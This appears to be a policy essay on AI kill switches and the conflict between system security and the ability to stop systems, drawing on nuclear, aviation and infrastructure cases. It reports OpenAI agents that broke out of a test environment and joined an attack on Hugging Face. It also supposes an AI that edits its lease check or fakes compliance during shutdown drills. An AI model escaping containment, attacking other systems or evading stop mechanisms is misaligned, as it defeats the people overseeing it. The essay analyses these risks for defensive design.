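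The British government has done more to seek powers to inspect AI companies than powers to stop AI systems. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an amendment it proposed to a cybersecurity bill in October would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since rejected a British AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on December 7 that he thought such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

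### The June 2026 suspension

The American government has already stopped two leading models without a law requiring kill switches. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards.

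The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The shutdown worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to obey.

Perez reports that the government cited no specific national security finding, and that the directive remains unpublished. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law. An executive order signed a week before the directive had not created such a process.

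Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. The filter was much narrower than the suspension, but it took time to build, while the suspension could be imposed immediately. An operator in a hurry will tend to use whatever stop already exists, so narrow stops are of little use unless they are prepared in advance.

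The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but they can do this only if they know which users to suspend. Anthropic could have obeyed the June order more precisely if it had collected proof of nationality from every user. Collecting it would have intruded on users' privacy and given hackers another set of documents to steal.

### How often people stop harmful AI

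Perez has also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. The study began with about 1,400 reported incidents. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each one, following a protocol Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez kept 1,213 incidents in the analysis and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them.

The study examined what was missing in cases where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of authority to order a stop. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly a lack of technical ability to stop the system. If this is right, a law that only gives officials more authority will help least with agents, the systems that most worry supporters of kill switches.

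The 80 percent figure is less reliable as a measure of how often stopping fails. An incident that somebody stopped early may never be recorded in a collection of harms. Some harms, such as a false statement that a chatbot makes once, are over before anyone could intervene. Using two coders helps catch individual errors, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The contrast between types of harm is probably more informative, unless the coders were biased in different ways for each type.

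Perez also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may start again. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and records, but it sets no conditions for restarting a system. Anthropic and the government had to work out those conditions themselves in June.

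A switch that anyone may use can still go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which needed no password or permission, and he died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping a system depends on institutional practice as well as equipment, and that people have to know the decision is theirs.

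### What "kill switch" can mean

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that people can stop an AI system at many levels, from the chips up to the software and networks it uses. Someone other than the model's developer or owner may control the switch at each level. A stop can be narrow or broad at any level. The table combines CSET's examples with the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act.

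| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer or hosting company | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone |
| Network | Carriers and network operators | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Hardware | Data center operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole site |

Different incidents require different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to close an account. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several organizations may have to act together. Before any of them can act, someone has to identify the source of the incident and who controls a suitable switch.

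In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. Perez cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they had set up, and 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even an official with full legal authority would not have known which company to order to stop.

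It is also unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered this incident. The bill excludes structured testing, and the agents were taking part in a test, though they had left the test environment.

Perez recommends a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it, and emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure. A single failure would then be less likely to prevent the agent from being stopped. Attackers would also have more mechanisms they could use to stop it, so each would need its own protection.

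### The security objection

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, oppose the AI Kill Switch Act in their Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its operators. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

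A switch that depends on the servers' ordinary passwords would fail in their scenario, but one with a separate circuit or network might not. How much danger a switch adds depends on what companies can already do. Any company that runs a model as an online service can turn it off, so an intruder with enough access can too. The bill would add little to this risk if companies only had to document and maintain their existing controls, but much more if they built a new mechanism that could stop every copy from one place. Better testing and resilience would be useful either way, but they do not provide a way to stop a system that has got past them.

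Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, made a similar argument about hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted telephone calls but let the US government obtain the keys. Researchers found security flaws in that chip. Reber said the feature that erases a lost phone is different because the phone's owner controls it.

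Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China. Foreign customers who believe Washington can turn off their chips have good reason to buy elsewhere, so Nvidia would probably have opposed a kill switch even if engineers could have made one quite safe. The security argument could still be right, and smart meters that utilities can disconnect remotely raise much the same concern.

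### Chips that need a license

Some researchers propose chips that run only with a valid license. In 2024 James Petrie published one such design, called offline licensing. A regulator signs a digital license for a particular chip, and the owner loads it onto the chip, which checks the signature before running. When the license is used up, the chip stops working until it gets a new one. The chip does not need a connection to the regulator, so an attacker has no radio or network command to imitate.

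The check is in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The chip must therefore reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed and block a return to older versions that lack the check. It also needs protected memory, so that an owner cannot reuse a license by erasing the record of its use. Petrie concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 chip already had these features, and that manufacturers might add licensing to existing chips within a year.

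Petrie acknowledged that an owner could still attack the hardware physically, but thought this might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for a large data center but weaker for someone who needs only a few chips.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, addressed the risk of abuse by arguing that controls on a chip do not require secret monitoring or an insecure back door. Petrie, Aarne and others later proposed making a more ambitious design fully open, so that buyers and rival governments could inspect it. Inspection can reveal a hidden command, but it cannot stop a government from refusing to renew licenses. A buyer abroad would still depend on that government's goodwill, although a refusal would be visible and would take effect only as existing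 licenses ran out.

A stolen key to a remote kill switch lets a thief stop chips, whereas a stolen licensing key mainly lets the thief issue valid licenses that keep chips running when the regulator wants them stopped. Several authorities could share the licensing key to make theft harder. To stop chips wrongly, an attacker would have to keep the regulator from renewing licenses until the existing ones ran out, which gives everyone some time to respond. Chips would also stop wrongly if the regulator lost its only key and could not renew their licenses.

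The key that signs firmware is more dangerous, because whoever holds it can approve a new version that ignores licenses or disables the chip. Chip manufacturers already hold such keys, so licensing would not create this risk, but it would give attackers and governments another reason to want those keys. A data center can limit the danger by deciding for itself when to install an update and testing it on a few chips first.

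### Which objections apply to every switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Every off-switch raises those questions, even one on a single laptop. The person in charge may use it wrongly or too late, the people who depend on the system lose it, and copies beyond the switch's reach keep running. The British government's objection is similarly general, since no national switch works beyond the country's borders.

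One stolen credential could stop everything only if there is a central switch. Suppose ten companies each serve a tenth of all users, and an attacker has a 2 percent chance per year of capturing any given switch. If all ten share one switch, everyone has a 2 percent chance of losing service together. If each has its own, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one company's users lose service is about 18 percent, but the chance that everyone does is almost zero. The average share of users affected is 2 percent either way. Separate switches are still safer against attack, because people can usually move to another company when only one has stopped.

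Off-switches are less reliable when officials need to stop everything. If each of ten companies has an independent 5 percent chance of failing to carry out an order in time, all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Colgan and colleagues saw the same difficulty in disconnecting a data center's network.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave each company with its own switch, so hackers would have no single national switch to target. But if thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities use one company's model, that company's switch would affect all of them. The company could let one employee suspend an account but require two to approve stopping the whole service. As in a process plant, the second approval would protect against misuse but could delay an emergency stop.

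## What the cases share and which designs keep both properties

In all nine cases, a measure that protects a system also makes it harder for its legitimate controllers to stop it. The table gives the usual arrangement, and most entries have exceptions.

| System | Protection | How it obstructs a stop | When communication fails | Who can still stop it | Safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile in flight | No destruct link for an enemy to misuse | No order can reach it | It flies on | Nobody on the launching side | No |
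| Armed drone | Steering or choosing targets without a radio link | A recall order needs the link | It circles, returns, lands or continues, depending on its program | The operator, while the link works | Yes, once it has landed |
| Process plant | Passwords and locks on the controls | A locked-out operator loses time in an emergency | It shuts down | Anyone who can reach a hard-wired button | Usually |
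| Wind or solar farm | Generating without contact with the grid operator | The grid operator cannot reduce its output | It keeps generating | A crew at the site, or the grid operator by disconnecting the whole farm | Yes for the farm, but the grid may need the power |
| Cloud service | Hardened routers, encrypted disks, automatic restarts | Engineers cannot get in, or the software undoes their stop | It usually keeps running | Engineers with working credentials, or staff who can cut the power | Usually, though users lose the service |
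| Data center | Batteries, generators and stored fuel | Cutting the grid supply does not stop the servers | It keeps running | The site's operator | Usually, though users lose the service |
| Smart contract | No administrator's key | Nobody has the power to stop it | It runs as long as the blockchain does | Most of the blockchain's operators, acting together | Sometimes, but a stop can trap users' money |
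| AI agent | Training to distrust instructions in files and web pages | A genuine stop order can look like an attack | It usually continues its task | Whoever controls the program or servers it runs on | Usually, unless it is partway through a critical task |
| Licensed AI chip | Signed licenses and firmware | A thief with the signing key can keep it running | It runs until its license is used up | Its owner at once, or the regulator by not renewing the license | Usually |

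Only the process plant and the licensed chip reliably stop by themselves when they lose contact for long enough. Both usually have a safe state, but so do wind farms and data centers, which keep running. A safe state makes it possible to stop by default, but designers choose that default only if they fear a missed stop more than an outage. A refinery that keeps running when it should stop can explode. If a wind farm stopped whenever it lost contact, hackers could cut off its power by breaking a modem.

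In six of the nine cases, someone standing next to the equipment can stop it. The exceptions are the missile and the drone, which are in the air, and the smart contract, which runs on computers in too many places. Going to the equipment is slow, but an attacker abroad can't do it, so requiring physical access is often the safest way to keep a stop available.

The cases also differ in whether the obstruction was deliberate. American commanders left the destruct link off their missiles so that no one could stop them in flight, and some developers gave up their keys for a similar reason. Nobody at Facebook intended to keep its own engineers away from the routers. An accidental obstruction should be easier to remove, because removing it takes away nothing the designers wanted.

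### How a lease stops a system nobody can reach

With a lease, the controller sends renewals for as long as the system should run and stops it by withholding them. The idea comes from file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, considered workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. The server gave a workstation a lease on a file for a set time, such as ten seconds, during which nobody could change the original without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed or lost contact, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change.

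Suppose a lease lasts *T* and the controller renews it every *r*. The system runs for at most *T* after the last renewal that gets through. A break in communication may begin just before a renewal is due, when *r* of the lease has elapsed, so the system is sure to survive only breaks of up to *T* − *r*.

With *T* = 60 minutes and *r* = 5 minutes, the system stops within 60 minutes of the last renewal, and a jammer has to block the link for at least 55 minutes to stop it. Doubling *T* to 120 minutes raises the jammer's minimum to 115 minutes, but an operator who has lost contact may then have to wait 120 minutes for the system to stop. Both times increase by 60 minutes because the lease runs out at the same moment whatever stopped the renewals.

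Renewing more often helps slightly. Cutting *r* from five minutes to one raises the longest break the system can survive from 55 minutes to 59, while the operator's longest wait stays at 60. Renewing every five minutes already works very well over a poor link. If the link loses one message in five at random, the chance of losing all eleven renewals due before a given lease expires is about one in 49 million. A jammer who blocks every message is much harder to withstand.

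Leases are especially useful for stopping many copies of a system, because a controller can withhold renewals without reaching any of the copies, whereas a stop order has to reach all of them. Gray and Cheriton used leases for files that many workstations shared. The server renewed everyone's leases with a single broadcast, and when somebody wanted to change a file, the server left that file out of the next broadcast and waited for its leases to expire. A server that had crashed and lost its records could wait for the length of the longest lease it had granted. Similarly, a controller who has lost track of some copies can wait for *T* and know that every copy that obeys its lease has stopped.

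But a copy may not stop when its lease expires. Gray and Cheriton assumed reasonably accurate clocks and excluded certain arbitrary or malicious failures. If a system's clock runs 10 percent slow, a 60-minute lease lasts almost 67 minutes. A hacker who can stop the clock, or an AI that can edit the program that checks it, can make the lease last indefinitely. The timer should therefore be in separate hardware that can cut the system's power.

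Anyone who steals the key that signs renewals can also keep the system running. If the renewal service fails for an hour, every copy stops at once, which would be bad for a hospital that depends on them.

### How many people should have to agree

The controllers also have to decide who may order a stop. Suppose five people each hold a key. A thief steals any given key with probability 0.05, and the other controllers can reach any given holder in an emergency with probability 0.9. All these events are independent. A false stop occurs if a thief gets enough keys, and a missed stop occurs if the controllers can't reach enough holders.

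If one key is enough, the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. The controllers are unable to stop the system only if all five holders are out of reach, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. If a stop takes three keys, a thief needs at least three, and the controllers are unable to stop the system if at least three holders are out of reach.

| Keys needed to stop | False stop | Missed stop |
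|---|---|---|
| One of five | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 2.26% | 0.046% |
| Three of five | 0.116% | 0.856% |

Requiring three keys instead of one makes false stops about 195 times rarer and missed stops 856 times more common. But missed stops were so rare with one key that both failure rates are below 1 percent with three, so three keys are clearly better if the two failures do similar harm.

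They often don't. Let *s* be the chance that the controllers need a stop during the period when the thefts might happen, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false stop. One key is better than three if 0.00855*sM* is greater than 0.225*F*, so *sM* must be more than about 26 times *F*. If the chance of needing a stop is 10 percent, missing it must be at least 263 times as bad as stopping by mistake. That is plausible for a chemical reactor but much less so for a payment network.

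Stopping and restarting can have different thresholds. If one key can stop the system but restarting it takes three, any holder can stop it immediately in an emergency, and a thief has only a 0.116 percent chance of being able to restart it after the controllers have stopped it. This makes sense where the system has a safe state, a short outage does little harm, and restarting too early could repeat the damage. Compound's rules for its pause guardian followed the same principle.

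A thief with one key could still stop the system after every restart. The controllers can prevent this by suspending a key after use until the other holders confirm the stop was genuine.

In systems where stopping does most of the harm, such as an aircraft or a hospital's power supply, a full stop should need at least as many approvals as a restart. A single holder might then be able to pause only the riskiest operations.

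### The Germanwings cockpit door

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door was strong enough to keep the captain out because regulators had required airlines to reinforce cockpit doors after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

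BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report, describes the cockpit door lock. To request entry, a crew member typed a code on a keypad, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. A pilot could then open the door or refuse.

The designers had also allowed for unconscious pilots. An emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could move a switch to LOCK, which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary.

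Because an unconscious pilot can't answer, the cockpit door opened if nobody inside responded to the emergency code. A hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code still couldn't get in if the pilot was awake, because whoever was in the cockpit could always refuse entry.

About half a minute after the captain left, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The voice recorder picked up the buzzer once, then four calls from the cabin, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit the ground about ten minutes after the descent began. A similar crash in Namibia in November 2013 killed 33 people. The captain was alone in the cockpit, and the recorder also picked up repeated knocking.

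Giving the captain the final say over who enters the cockpit would not have solved the problem, because sometimes the captain is the person who must be kept out. In March 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight to Las Vegas began talking incoherently about religion and then left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board. When the flight's captain tried to get back in with a code, the first officer asked passengers to restrain him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. The first officer was right to keep him out, although the captain was normally the legitimate controller.

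BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". If trusting the wrong side could destroy the aircraft in either case, the side that is less often dangerous should have final control over the door. BEA considered hijacking the greater threat and did not recommend changing the door.

They considered several alternatives. A departing pilot could take a key, but hijackers could attack that pilot in the cabin and steal it. A fingerprint reader would have much the same weakness, because hijackers could force the pilot to use it. Moving the door back to put a lavatory inside the protected area would give pilots less reason to leave, but passengers would lose that lavatory.

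### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in and can open the door if something goes wrong. BEA thought another person's presence might also deter a suicidal pilot, but noted that this could not rule out suicide. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew the plane into the ground while the co-pilot was in the cockpit and unable to prevent it.

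German unions for pilots and flight attendants suggested abolishing the rule within months. EASA left the choice to airlines in 2016, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) quotes the airlines' association as saying that the rule did not increase security and created other risks. Travel Market Report's *Germany Erases Two Person Cockpit Requirement* mentions two of these risks: the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" and the loss of a crew member who might have to deal with an emergency in the cabin. The door has to open anyway when a pilot leaves, which weakens the first objection. The added risk is probably that it stays open longer while two people change places.

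EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a bulletin issued in May, restored the original recommendation. EASA had concluded that the rule's risks did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, based on experience in Europe and in countries that require it, including the United States, China and Japan. The bulletin advises airlines to keep the door open as briefly as possible, use attendants with more than a year's experience at the airline and keep them out of the pilots' seats. Airlines may still do without the rule if they can show that other measures are equally safe.

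The other person in the cockpit may also be the attacker. On September 30, 2026, Gulf Times' *Horror aboard flydubai as cockpit stabbing stuns all* (2026) reported an attack on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The captain described an assault by the co-pilot that forced the aircraft to divert to Saudi Arabia, according to Global Arab Network's *Flydubai Pilot Recounts Mid-Air Assault by Co-Pilot* (2026). The passengers later reached Israel safely. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates allege that the co-pilot planned to seize control and target Ben Gurion Airport, according to Pavithran's *flydubai incident*.

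Kirby (2026), in *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*, reported that the main US pilots' union wants airlines to add a second barrier to aircraft already in service. The barrier protects the cockpit from passengers while the door is open, so it would reduce one risk of the two-person rule, but it would not protect against a dangerous pilot inside.

### Separate paths, partial stops and drills

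A separate stop path gives the controllers another chance when the usual one fails. It has to be independent of the usual path, unlike Facebook's out-of-band access, which went down along with the main network. But each added path also gives an attacker another way to cause a false stop, and the attacker can choose the weakest. Requiring someone to be at the equipment limits such an attack to one site at a time.

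Separate paths also do little against an attacker who hides the problem, as the Triton hackers apparently hoped to, because nobody will know to use them.

A partial stop suspends only some of what a system does. An operator might block an agent's payments but let it finish a report. A mistaken partial stop does less harm than a mistaken full one, so one person can have the authority to order it and is likely to act sooner. But an attacker can use whatever is still running. An agent that can no longer spend money may still be able to copy itself to another server. An attacker might even trigger a partial stop to suspend the monitoring and leave everything else on.

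Regular drills find faults in a stop path before anyone needs it. Suppose a hidden fault disables the path once every five years on average, and each drill exposes any fault, which staff fix immediately. The path would then be out of order about 9 percent of the time with yearly drills and less than 1 percent with monthly drills. But a full drill is a planned outage, and a plant that has to restart every month takes on the risks of restarting.

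An attacker who knows when shutdown drills are scheduled can use one to hide an attack, or convince staff that a real stop order is only a drill. Malware or a capable AI might also recognize a drill, let it succeed and block the real order later. Unannounced drills make these tactics harder. But staff who are used to surprise orders may be quicker to obey a forged one, so they still need a way to check who sent it.

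### Guidance on interrupting AI agents

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from an international meeting, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. A second meeting in Singapore, in May 2026, led to more specific guidance on AI agents. One of its ten principles is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

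Under the guidance, developers should build stops that work outside the agent's own reasoning, so that the stops don't depend on its cooperation. Developers should also provide milder measures, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent, and the companies that use agents should decide in advance when each measure is appropriate.

Stopping an agent doesn't restore the files it has deleted, so the guidance makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing the agent's actions where necessary. Google Cloud has suggested bundling an agent's actions so that operators can reverse them together. This works for edits to a database but not for an email that someone has already read.

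This is good advice for dealing with an agent that ignores or resists a stop order. The interruptibility principle requires a switch that the agent can't tamper with, but it doesn't specify how to keep a hacker from using that switch or what the agent should do if it loses contact with its operators. The guidance also doesn't cover agents that work as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals.

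### Is the tradeoff only poor engineering?

Much of the evidence supports the view that good design would remove the conflict between security and stopping. The bug in Cloudflare's kill switch added no security. The key switch on a Triconex controller can keep hackers from changing the program without delaying a shutdown. A fiber-optic cable protects a drone pilot's order to turn away as well as the order to attack. Two-of-three voting makes both false and missed stops rarer than a single sensor does.

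These designs work because they add something, such as another sensor or a link that an enemy cannot jam. The argument is much weaker when a system has no such addition. Suppose a system has heard nothing for an hour and stops with probability *s*. The chance of a false stop is *s* if its operator wants it to continue, and the chance of a missed stop is 1 − *s* if its operator is trying to stop it. These add up to 1 whatever *s* is, so better software can't reduce the total.

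Engineers can make total loss of contact less common by adding links. If one link fails 10 percent of the time, three independent links all fail at once only 0.1 percent of the time. That may be enough for a system that faces only accidents, but it doesn't help against an enemy who can jam all three at the critical moment. Operators can also set limits in advance, such as a time limit for a drone, but only for situations they foresee.

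An insider with a valid credential creates the same difficulty. When the Germanwings co-pilot kept the cockpit door locked, the lock received the same signal that a loyal pilot would have sent to keep out a hijacker, so a better lock would not have helped. Another person in the cockpit can supply new information, as another sensor does. But that person may be mistaken, overpowered or hostile, and there is no time to consult a larger group when an aircraft is ten minutes from the ground.

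The engineer is therefore right about many of the failures in these cases, but not about silence or the authorized insider. Some of the remaining risk is easier to reduce before anyone reaches the controls. After the crash, BEA made eleven recommendations on matters such as pilots' medical checks, their loss of income when unfit to fly, and when doctors should break confidentiality. None concerned the door. Two weeks before the flight, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities.
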